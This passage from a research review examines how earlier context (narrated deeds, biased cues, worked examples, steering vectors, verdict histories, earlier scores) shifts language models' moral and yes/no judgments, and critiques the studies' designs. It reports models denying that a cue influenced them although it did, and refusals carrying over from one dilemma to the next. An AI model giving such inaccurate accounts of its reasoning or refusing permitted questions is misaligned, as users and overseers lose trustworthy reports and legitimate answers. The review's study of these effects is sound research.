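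A single bad deed had the opposite effect in Qwen, lowering the log-odds by 0.35, but this was not significant. The increase after several bad deeds also hardly appears in the probabilities, so the supposed compensation may come mostly from decisions Qwen was already nearly certain about, where even a large change in log-odds alters few choices.

Even a real increase could have a cause other than compensation. Three bad deeds in a row can look like a test, and a model trained to behave well might respond by choosing the most generous option. Attributing the bad deeds to a stranger would help separate the two explanations, because Alex would have no reason to make amends for someone else's conduct.

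### Someone else's deeds and pleasant events

La Cava and Tagarelli did run this control with good deeds. Crediting the deed to another named person significantly reduced its effect in four models, but in three, the other person's deed still raised the log-odds of the best option compared with a neutral deed. They report these results only in log-odds.

| Model | Alex's good deed | Another person's good deed |
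|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +1.04* | +0.59* |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.21* | +0.14* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.24* | +0.11 |
| Ministral 8B | +0.10* | +0.06* |

The table includes the four models in which the reduction was significant. In the three where the other person's deed had a detectable effect, that effect was between 56% and 67% of the original size. Much of the effect therefore doesn't depend on the model playing someone with a good record, so consistency with that person's character can't explain all of it. Reading about anyone's good conduct seems to be enough to produce part of the effect.

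The record may not even have to describe conduct. In another control, it described something pleasant but morally irrelevant, which raised the log-odds in three models, including Gemma 2 9B (+0.41). A good deed had a significantly larger effect than a pleasant event in only two of the eight models, Ministral and OLMo 2 1B, and the difference in OLMo 2 1B was tiny. The estimated difference in Gemma was large (0.64), but its interval includes zero. These prompts therefore give only weak evidence that moral content matters beyond the sentence's pleasant tone.

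### Changing the internal representation

La Cava and Tagarelli then tried to reproduce the effect without putting a good deed in the prompt. As a model processes text, it holds a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer of the network updates that list. They recorded these internal states for prompts with good and neutral deeds, and took the difference between the averages:

direction = average state with a good deed − average state with a neutral deed

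They calculated the direction from 180 pairs, used another 60 to choose the layer and the position in the text, and tested the direction on the remaining 120. The state with the good deed lay further along the direction than the state with the neutral deed in 71–93% of the test pairs, depending on the model, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

To steer a choice, the researchers took a prompt with a neutral deed and either added the direction to the model's internal state at every token or subtracted it. At a strength of about 10% of the state's usual size, adding the direction raised the probability of the best option by up to 17.1 points (in Gemma 2 2B), and subtracting it lowered the probability by up to 16.4 points (in Gemma 2 9B). The change was significant in 14 of 16 tests, which covered adding and subtracting in each of eight models. In seven models, adding the direction had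 a larger effect than writing a good deed into the prompt, and the difference was significant in four of them when measured by probability. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, a good deed in the prompt shifted the probability by only 3.2 points.

The steering results are better evidence than the prompts alone that moral content matters. The moral direction had a larger effect than a direction built from pleasant non-moral events in 14 of the 16 comparisons. However, the researchers had chosen the layer partly because the moral direction did better there, which gave it an advantage.

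Steering shows that this direction is enough to change a choice, but a model might not rely on it when it reads about a good deed. In six models, the researchers took the direction from the last token before the answer, where the internal state may already reflect the coming choice. The direction could partly represent "pick the generous option", in which case it would change choices regardless of what the history contributed. The results from the two Gemma models are more convincing because their directions come from the end of the record, before the decision appears. A stronger test would remove the direction from prompts that contain a good deed and check whether the deed's effect disappears.

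### Cues that favour one side

Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, studied prompt text that recommends one of the options, which the narrated deeds in MoralLedger don't do. For each choice, they ran the prompt without a cue, with a cue favouring one side, and with the same cue favouring the other. In their main task, the model says which of two groups it would prefer to save from death. The groups contain one to ten people each and differ in a trait such as age, wealth or handedness. They also adapted BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral choices.

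Six of the seven cues are single sentences, such as a claim about a survey or the user's own preference. The seventh consists of three worked examples. In the life-saving task, these are earlier exchanges in the conversation in which the model supposedly chose the favoured group each time, even though that group was smaller. Because these exchanges appear where the model's own verdicts would normally be, they resemble carryover more closely than anything else in the studies that supply earlier conduct.

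The researchers tested five models: GPT-5.2, Qwen3-235B, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B. Across all seven cues, the average shift in how often a model chose one side was 15.0 points in the life-saving task, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. Running the prompts without a cue a second time changed the same rates by only 1.1, 1.7 and 2.5 points, so chance explains little of this. (They did the repeat runs for the first two tasks without reasoning only.)

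These averages ignore the direction of each shift, so a model that moves away from the cue counts as much as one that follows it. Comparing the results under the two opposite cues comes closer to measuring the effect of earlier verdicts. In the life-saving task, reversing the cue changed the average choice rate by 15 points (gender) to 34 points (age).

The two comparisons sometimes differ sharply. Without reasoning or a cue, GPT-5.2 chose to save rich people over poor people 15% of the time. This rose to 40% after examples that favoured the poor and 48% after examples that favoured the rich. The examples raised the rate by 29 points on average, but which group they favoured made a difference of only 8 points. An experimenter who compared only the examples favouring the rich with the no-cue baseline would have reported 33 points of assimilation.

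Models' answers also shifted in the opposite direction from the cue in 17.7% of the significant effects in the life-saving task and 10.5% of those on BBQ. When Blandfort and colleagues asked models about such cases, 78% of the responses identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. Asking a model whether its earlier verdict influenced the next one is therefore unlikely to show whether it did.

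One of their small pilot tests comes close to writing an institution's earlier conduct into the prompt. GPT-5.2, again without reasoning, had to choose which group's visa applications to process first. It chose applicants from a church council over applicants from an Islamic centre 89% of the time. When the prompt added that the office had typically prioritised the church group, this fell to 11%. When the prompt said the office had typically prioritised the Islamic centre's group, it rose to 98%. This is an extreme contrast effect, perhaps because the model took the precedent as a sign of discrimination to correct. The test covers only one pair of groups, but it shows that past conduct can push a model towards the opposite choice even when the new decision is nearly the same as the earlier ones.

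### Worked examples and reasoning

Worked examples shifted choices by an average of 21 points in the life-saving task, more than any other cue. Only 9% of their significant effects in that task backfired, and none did on BBQ.

Reasoning more than tripled the examples' effect in log-odds, raising it by 223% in the life-saving task and 251% on BBQ. With reasoning, the effects of emotional appeals, user preferences and role-play fell by an average of 65% in the life-saving task and changed much less on BBQ. This may be because, in their reasoning text, models often dismissed social pressure as a bad reason for a moral choice but treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule of the task. For example, after seeing examples that favoured right-handed people, Grok noted the pattern and looked for an assumption that would make right-handed people's lives more valuable.

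The ICML 2026 abstract for the same work reports both the 12–18 point shifts and the larger effect of examples when models reason. The paper's broader conclusion that reasoning reduces sensitivity to most kinds of cue is less well supported, because on BBQ reasoning increased average sensitivity in three of the four models tested with and without it. The larger effect of worked examples applies only to the life-saving task and BBQ, and examples had weaker effects on DailyDilemmas.

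Refusals complicate the result for Qwen3-235B with reasoning. In the life-saving task, it gave invalid answers only when the prompt contained biased examples, and far more often for some directions of bias than for others. In the wealth comparisons, 61.3% of its answers were invalid after examples that favoured the rich, and 14.6% after examples that favoured the poor. Blandfort and colleagues calculate its preferences from only the valid answers.

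A model can also infer the wrong rule from the examples. The favoured group is always the smaller one, so the examples equally fit a rule of saving fewer people, and some models did infer that rule. A model that followed it would choose each group about equally often across the whole task, because the researchers balanced the group sizes. Its choices could change completely with no effect on the measured group preference. The same problem would arise with real carryover if an experimenter measured only one of the things a model might learn from an earlier verdict.

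The experiment also had no version that showed the three earlier questions without the answers. Comparing examples with no cue therefore can't separate the effect of reading the choices from the effect of reading more questions of the same kind.

### Text with no moral content

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put unrelated short stories before moral dilemmas, which provides a control for the effect of any preceding text. They selected ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant stories, about things like a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from ordinary duties. The stories average 941 characters, much longer than MoralLedger's one-line deeds.

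In the main test, the prompt gave the story, then the word "Later", then the dilemma. Shaw and colleagues measured the probability of the option that follows a common moral rule, such as not killing, when the other option breaks it. They ran each dilemma with each story and with no story, using both answer orders.

Llama 3.2 3B changed the most. On dilemmas with a clearly preferable option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered its probability of following the rule by more than 30 points compared with no story. The gap between unpleasant and neutral stories was much smaller in every model, at most a little over 10 points. Most of Llama's drop therefore seems to come from having any story in the prompt, and even pleasant stories lowered its score.

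The other models showed smaller and more orderly effects. In every model, scores were lowest after unpleasant stories, and they usually rose after pleasant ones. The stories also affected judgments of other people's behaviour. Qwen3-4B's probability of calling an everyday action wrong was over 20 points higher after unpleasant stories than after no story, and over 15 points higher than after neutral ones. GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model in the study, showed no significant change on that test. Reasoning reduced but did not remove the effects on the clear dilemmas, and telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

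MoralLedger also tested Llama 3.2 3B, and replacing a bad deed with a good one changed the model's choices by 5.2 points. The comparison is rough because the dilemmas differ, but an irrelevant story had about six times that effect. Researchers who test for carryover by comparing a fresh context with a conversation containing an earlier dilemma could easily mistake this kind of disturbance for moral influence. They also need a control text similar in length and mood to the earlier dilemma.

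Blandfort and colleagues found something similar when they replaced informative cues with irrelevant sentences about the same groups. Llama 3.3 70B without reasoning shifted more after a survey about which group listens to more jazz than after one about which group people would save. In the other models, and in Llama with reasoning, informative cues had on average more than twice the effect of irrelevant ones.

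### Why a model's own verdict may act differently

The difference between the effects of good and bad deeds in MoralLedger is the best evidence here that the moral direction of earlier text can affect a later choice, because both versions contain a short deed and neither contains an answer to copy. Mood may still explain part of the difference. Worked examples have much larger effects, but they include an answer to a question of the same form, so the model can follow the pattern without any moral consideration.

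A deed described in the prompt mainly gives the model information about a person. If so, its effect should shrink when the later question is about somebody else, or when the model has to judge an action instead of playing a character. A worked example gives the model information about the task, so its effect should depend on the number of examples and how closely the next question resembles them. Telling the model that the examples came from a different task with different rules should weaken that effect.

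The model's own verdict appears in the same place as a worked example, and when both are a single word, the text can be identical. They usually differ in how surprising they are. With reasoning, the models in the life-saving task chose the larger group about 97% of the time. If each choice of the smaller group had a 3% chance, three in a row would occur about once in 37,000 conversations. Such a sequence is strong evidence that something about the task is unusual, whereas the model can learn little from its ordinary verdict on the switch case about how the footbridge question will differ from any other.

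The large effects of biased examples may therefore apply more to conversations with rare histories than to ordinary ones. An experimenter could test this by supplying the model's usual verdicts in one conversation and an equal number of unusual ones in another, then posing the same later dilemma in both. If surprise causes the effects, approval of the push after the usual verdicts should be close to approval after the same earlier dilemmas without answers.

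## Runs of yes or no verdicts in non-moral judging

Companies use language models to review code, moderate comments and grade answers, often with many items in one conversation. Researchers have tested whether a run of earlier verdicts changes the next one in such settings. The questions aren't moral, but the largest experiment compares verdicts on the same item in a fresh context and after a history of verdicts, which the moral studies rarely do.

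That experiment comes from *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), a single-author preprint first posted in May 2026 and revised in June. Temkit asked 12 models yes or no questions in 84,088 calls. The questions were "Is this code production-ready?", "Is this comment appropriate?" and, for meals, "Is this a healthy choice?" Each question had 21 test items, of which seven were clearly good, seven clearly bad and seven borderline. Every model was meant to judge each item ten times in a fresh context and ten times after each of 12 histories. The histories contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with answers that were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

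Temkit describes the models as conforming to their own earlier pattern, but the earlier answers in the main experiment were scripted, not produced by the models. The scripted answers were also correct, with "no" for bad code and "yes" for good code, so a history of mostly "no" answers was also a history of mostly bad code. The experiment therefore measures the joint effect of the code and the verdicts. Measuring the effect of the verdicts alone would require pairing the same code with different answers.

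### Which way the answers moved

Temkit summarises each comparison with a bias score:

Score = P(target answer after the history) − P(target answer in a fresh context)

The target answer is "yes" after a mostly "yes" history and "no" after the other two kinds, so a positive score means that the model moved towards the history's majority answer. The average score is about −5 points (d = −0.17, where d is the average divided by the standard deviation of the scores). Yet Temkit presents this negative average as a pull towards the history, and elsewhere treats a negative score as a move towards "no" regardless of the target.

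The two interpretations lead to opposite findings. The table shows the separate scores from the May version, which covered 11 models, converted into changes in the share of "yes" answers.

| Earlier answers | Published score | Change in "yes" if the formula is right | Change in "yes" if the wording is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.107 | +10.7 points | −10.7 points |
| Evenly split | −0.097 | +9.7 points | −9.7 points |
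| Mostly "yes" | +0.049 | +4.9 points | +4.9 points |
| Mostly "yes" minus mostly "no" | | −5.8 points | +15.6 points |

If the formula is right, every kind of history made "yes" more likely, and histories of mostly "no" verdicts had the largest effect, which is a contrast effect. If the wording is right, the result is assimilation and is almost three times as large.

The appendices support the formula. One lists forum comments on which GPT-4.1 Nano completely reversed its verdict, including "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" Nano called this comment inappropriate in all ten fresh runs and appropriate in all ten runs after a history of mostly "no" verdicts. Temkit scores this change as −1.00, which matches the formula.

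Nano's output probabilities on the code items also fit the formula. Its average probability of "yes" was 0.13 in a fresh context and rose after both mostly "yes" and mostly "no" histories. On the same items, Temkit reports a score of −0.30 for Nano after an evenly split history. This score can't be a fall in "yes" answers, because their rate could drop by only about 13 percentage points.

The conflict is still unresolved because the June revision contains both descriptions and these checks cover only one model. The project's code repository, chutapp's *AMEL* on GitHub, summarizes the finding as "Assimilation, not contrast". It also lists the raw responses as part of the public data, so a recount could settle the direction for the whole set of models. Until then, the direction is uncertain, though the formula is the better guide.

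A contrast effect would make sense here, since a merely rude comment may look acceptable after a run of threats and hate speech, whatever verdicts those earlier comments received. But contrast doesn't explain why "yes" also became more likely after mostly "yes" histories, so under the formula there would also have to be a second effect common to all histories.

Under the formula, the headline average is a poor measure because it combines changes in "no" for two kinds of history with changes in "yes" for the third. If every history raised "yes" by 9 points, the three scores would be −9, −9 and +9. They would average −3, even though whether the earlier verdicts were "yes" or "no" made no difference.

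In Temkit, the average score was +0.051 when the history's majority answer matched the item's label and −0.110 when it didn't. Temkit interprets this as models staying close to the item's own evidence and resisting the history. But by the formula, a model that simply resisted the history would score zero, and −0.110 means that the answers moved away from the history on average.

### How much the answers moved

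Histories changed many answers, whatever the direction. In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the most common answer over ten runs differed from the most common answer in a fresh context. There was no repeat-run baseline, but chance probably explains little of this. Only about 6% of the scores in the revised data came from items on which the model was highly uncertain, answering "yes" in roughly three to seven of ten fresh runs. Even if half of those majorities flipped by chance, they would account for about 3 of the 15.3 percentage points.

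The shift was largest for items on which a model's answers were uncertain. In the revised version, d was −0.36 for highly uncertain items and −0.15 for items that always got the same answer in a fresh context. In the May version, the average scores were −12.7 and −4.1 points, respectively.

Temkit also reports a correlation of 0.47 between uncertainty and the absolute value of the score. This is weaker evidence because, with only ten runs per condition, chance alone produces larger differences when the model is uncertain. If a model is split 50–50, two sets of ten runs would differ by about 18 points on average by chance, while a model that always gives the same answer would show no difference.

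Again ignoring the sign, scores after mostly "no" histories were on average 1.52 times as large as those after mostly "yes" histories (1.62 times in the May version). Temkit concludes that negative histories have a stronger pull, but if the formula is right, they push answers further away.

Models differed considerably. The table gives the average score over all histories, in percentage points, from the revised version.

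| Model | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −12.9 | −15.7 to −10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | −12.0 | −14.5 to −9.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −9.4 | −12.8 to −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −7.7 | −10.2 to −5.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −7.4 | −10.0 to −4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −7.1 | −10.3 to −3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −6.0 | −8.4 to −3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −4.1 | −5.8 to −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −3.8 | −5.5 to −2.1 |
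| Qwen3.5 4B | −1.6 | −3.0 to −0.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | +2.5 | +1.6 to +3.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | +3.2 | +0.8 to +5.6 |

The results for all models except Qwen3.5 4B and Qwen3 30B remain significant after correction for the number of tests. Among the OpenAI and Anthropic models, larger ones had smaller scores. The larger of the two Gemini models had the larger score, but each made less than a fifth as many calls as most of the other models. Temkit calls Qwen3 4B contrarian because its score is positive, but the paper defines a positive score as conformity.

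The average score in the May version also differed by domain: −10.6 points for code review, −3.0 for content moderation and −2.4 for meals. The intervals around these averages are too narrow because they were calculated as if every score were independent, although each domain has only 21 items. According to the revised version, differences between items account for 6.6% of the variance in scores. A rough calculation that allows for this gives an interval for content moderation from about −6 points to almost zero, so the evidence that the effect occurs in all three domains is weaker than the tiny p-values suggest.

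Missing answers add further uncertainty. The sorting software could not find a clear "yes" or "no" in 7.1% of answers, often because the model had said that it depended. The rate was 28% for Qwen3 30B and 22% for Claude Opus 4.6. It was also higher in fresh contexts (9.7%) than after any kind of history (6.3–7.4%), perhaps because examples of definite answers encourage a model to give one.

Temkit calculated how far the missing answers could move the overall result if they all favoured one side. The bounds for d are −0.03 and −0.32. Neither extreme is realistic, but a d of −0.03 would mean almost no effect.

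### Five turns or fifty

The effect of 50-verdict histories was not significantly larger than that of five-verdict histories. The fitted change over the 45 extra turns is about 0.2 points. Temkit infers that a model detects the pattern within a few turns and that extending it adds nothing. The shortest history had five turns, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a single earlier verdict. The revised version also reports that Nano's output probabilities levelled off cleanly after five turns but Llama 3.2 3B's did not.

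A follow-up experiment casts doubt on whether the models were detecting a pattern. With Nano and Llama on code review, Temkit placed five biased turns at the start of a 50-turn history, at the end, or spread throughout. The other 45 turns were evenly split. The scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38 respectively, and Temkit concludes that five biased turns are enough in any position. But an evenly split 50-turn history with no biased turns gave −0.30 for Nano and −0.45 for Llama on the same items. These also average about −0.38, so the biased turns seem to have added nothing.

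It mattered that the history contained judgments. When Temkit replaced the 50 judgments with factual questions, such as the capital of France, Nano's score shrank to −0.05, which chance could explain, and Llama's to −0.18. Perhaps a model learns from a few worked examples how strictly to apply a vague standard like "production-ready", and learns little from more. That would produce the same flat curve from five turns to 50, whichever answer was in the majority. Code review is the most affected domain, so this may not hold for the others.

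Temperature may not explain why Nano's average score after mostly "no" histories was −28 points at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7 but −11 at 1.0. The published p-values fit 21 items at the two lower temperatures and 63 at 1.0, so the comparison is probably between code review alone and all three domains together, and that difference would explain the gap by itself.

### When the earlier verdicts are the model's own

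Temkit did test the effect of models' own earlier answers, on a smaller scale. Three models each judged all 21 items of a domain in one conversation, with their earlier answers visible. When the items ran from clearly good to clearly bad, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by position 14. The main text attributes this to self-reinforcing bias, but an appendix notes that the items themselves get worse, so the rise would be expected in fresh contexts too. When good and bad items alternated, there was no drift. The average score in that order was −11.6 points relative to a fresh context, but its direction is again unclear, and a mixed conversation has no majority answer for the model to follow.

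*Judged in Company* (2026) provides a sharper test because it edits the earlier verdicts after the model has produced them. In its experiments, a model judges several items together in a batch. Shuffling the model's earlier verdicts among the neighbouring items changed 5–19% of its decisions on the target item. Lowering every earlier verdict by one level, except those already at the lowest, changed 8–54%.

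Shuffling the earlier verdicts keeps the number of each the same, so a habit of giving the most common answer can't explain the changes that follow. The match between each text and its verdict might explain them, since a text followed by the wrong verdict could suggest a different standard. Only 2–12% of decisions changed when the earlier verdicts were replaced with those the model gives when it judges the same neighbouring texts alone. *Judged in Company* notes that verdicts that fit the texts may simply disturb the model less.

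The effects of the neighbours' texts and verdicts were also not additive, since changing either one had almost as much effect as replacing the whole context. An experimenter who measured the influence of an earlier dilemma's facts and verdict in separate experiments therefore could not assume that the two effects sum to the total carryover.

The similarity between items may also matter. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) estimates how strongly a behaviour persists from one turn to the next. Persistence was strongest for refusals and weakest for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), and it disappeared in incoherent conversations. If moral verdicts behave the same way, a run of trolley cases should show more carryover than a mixture of unrelated dilemmas, as Petrinovich and O'Neill concluded about people. Persistent refusals would also be a practical problem, because a model that declines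 the first dilemma may decline the next one for that reason alone.

### The same question thirty times

Models tend to move away from their favourite answer when the same question is repeated in one conversation. Vo and colleagues found this over 30 repeats in all eight models they tested, including GPT-4o. The favourite answer's share was 15 to 35 percentage points lower in the long conversation for questions that asked for an opinion, and 29 to 49 points lower for requests for a random choice, depending on the model. They reshuffled the options at every turn, so a preference for one position can't explain the change.

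GPT-4o's answers also varied more in the long conversation on hard factual questions, where variety has no value. Its most common answer fell from 68% of fresh conversations to 39% of turns in the long one. On easy questions, the correct answer stayed dominant. Some opinions were just as stable. When Vo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to vote for Trump or Biden in a virtual election, it chose Biden every time, whether or not it could see its earlier votes. When they asked it to pick one of the two at random, the split between them became close to even in the long conversation.

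This partly agrees with Temkit's result, since in both the conversation history shifts weak answers more easily than firm ones. The direction of the effect is harder to apply to moral dilemmas, because repeating a question invites a different answer in a way that asking a new question doesn't.

### An earlier score for the same item

Earlier verdicts on the same item have the opposite effect, at least when they are given as labels. An automated judge often receives a revised text with the score from a previous round. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as judges on 20 fixed texts, in 192,000 attempted calls. One prompt did not mention earlier rounds, a second described the text as a revision, and a third added an attempt number and an earlier score. They drew that score at random from 0 to 3.99 on a five-point scale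 and did not tell the models that it was unrelated to the text.

The third prompt lowered the average rating for seven of the eight judges compared with the plain prompt. The drop was 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Their shares of ratings at or above the acceptance mark of 4 fell by 14 and 22 percentage points, respectively.

Because every earlier score was below that mark, the lower ratings could reflect either a pull towards the number itself or the information that the text had already failed. Comparing different earlier scores within the third prompt can separate these explanations, but Kapetanovic and colleagues did this for only a few texts, and the results conflict. GPT-4.1 rated one piece of creative writing almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. For one summary, however, the new rating rose by about 0.27 points with each additional point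 in the earlier score.

Their test with labels is clearer. They took 219 company messages that an older classifier had labelled correctly, and gave GPT-4.1 one of the two wrong labels, chosen at random, as the earlier verdict. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages that the model labelled correctly without an earlier verdict, it switched to the assigned wrong label on 17 (10.2%).

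The answers moved specifically towards the supplied verdict, so this was more than a general loss of accuracy. The published percentages convert to a rise from 25 answers to 41 for the assigned wrong label, but only from 27 to 28 for the other wrong label, assuming that every answer was one of the three labels.

This is assimilation, but it isn't carryover between cases. Someone else's verdict on a message is evidence about how to label that message, so a model that doesn't know the label is random has some reason to give it weight. A verdict on the switch case is much less direct evidence about the footbridge case. When warned to ignore the earlier information, GPT-4.1 lost no accuracy on average in the label test, but the same kind of warning did not reduce the drop in its ratings of the summary.

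### Repeating a word or applying a principle

A model may be certain about a moral dilemma that divides people, so even if verdicts on uncertain items change the most, verdicts on contested dilemmas may not change more than verdicts on clear ones. In Temkit's revised data, 79% of the scores for items labelled borderline came from models that had given the same answer in every fresh run. An experimenter therefore has to choose dilemmas by running the model on them first, not by how hard they look.

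The larger obstacle is that a run of "no" answers about code repeats both a word and a judgment, so a model could copy the word without considering the item. Applying a principle is different, because the same principle can require "yes" to one question and "no" to the next.

Temkit tried to test whether histories of "no" answers or histories of rejection had the larger effect by replacing "Is this code production-ready?" with "Should this code be rejected?" The wording changed in both the history and the test question, so repeating the word still meant repeating the judgment. With the new wording, Nano's ratio fell from 1.41 to 1.12 and Llama's from 1.11 to 0.98. With 21 items per model, the differences between the two kinds of history were not significant under either wording.

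A crossed design changes only the later question. The experimenter first presents five dilemmas and asks the model whether an action that would kill one person and save several is permissible. The experimenter also supplies the answers, which are all "yes" in one set of conversations and all "no" in another. In half of each set, the experimenter then asks whether pushing the man off the footbridge is permissible, and in the other half, whether it is forbidden. The principle of preferring fewer deaths supports "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. The table gives invented probabilities of answering "yes".

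| Earlier answers | "Is pushing permissible?" | "Is pushing forbidden?" |
|---|---|---|
| Five "yes" | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Five "no" | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Difference | +30 points | −10 points |

If the effects of the word and the earlier approval add, as in the earlier example with reversed labels, copying the word accounts for 10 points here (the average of +30 and −10) and approval accounts for 20 (half the gap between them). Ruling out the preference for affirming statements, which Huang found in single dilemmas, would still require neutral labels such as A and B.

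The 20 points could still come from general leniency, because a model that has approved of five killings may approve of almost anything. To test for a principle, the experimenter can keep the wording and change the facts. Suppose a mother could save her child by diverting a trolley onto a track where it will kill two strangers, and the model is again asked whether this is permissible. After five approvals based on the number of lives saved, copying the word and general leniency both favour "yes", while the principle favours "no". If the earlier approvals lower the share of "yes" answers, the model is applying something like the principle, but if they raise it, copying or leniency is stronger than the principle.

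An experiment on moral verdicts should include a history with equal numbers of yes and no verdicts, to test whether merely having judged several dilemmas changes the next verdict, as earlier judging seems to in code review. It should also include histories of one, two and five dilemmas, because Temkit's shortest history had as much effect as its longest, and many users will ask about only two or three cases.
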